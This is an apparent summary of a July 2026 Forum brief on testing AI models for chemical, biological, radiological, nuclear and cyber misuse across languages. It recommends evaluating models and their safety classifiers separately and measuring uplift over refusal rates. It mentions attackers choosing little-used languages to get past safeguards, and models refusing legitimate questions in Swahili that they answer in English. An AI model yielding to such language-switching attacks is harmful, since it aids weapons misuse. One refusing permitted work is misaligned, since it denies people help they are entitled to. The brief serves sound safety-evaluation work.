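The Forum's July 2026 brief is about tests for the most serious misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and with advanced cyberattacks. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and tests for these dangers are mostly in English. The brief says it is often unclear whether a failure outside English comes from the model or from the separate classifiers that filter its inputs and outputs. It therefore recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Otherwise, a developer could retrain the model when the fault is in a classifier.

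The brief also advises against relying only on machine-translated English tests. It recommends that native-speaking experts write and grade the questions, and that automatic judges be checked separately in each language. It also asks developers to report results by language and type of harm, along with how often human raters disagreed. Since nobody can test every language in full, the Forum suggests thorough tests for a few priority languages, basic tests for more, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. It recommends broader coverage in tests of deliberate attacks, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few people use with the model.

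The Forum considers a refusal rate insufficient for these dangers and aims to measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other resources in the same language. A vague answer in Swahili might add little if the same information is easy to find in Swahili, and more if it isn't. The recommendations don't cover unwarranted refusals, such as when a model answers a biologist's or security engineer's legitimate question in English but refuses it in Swahili.
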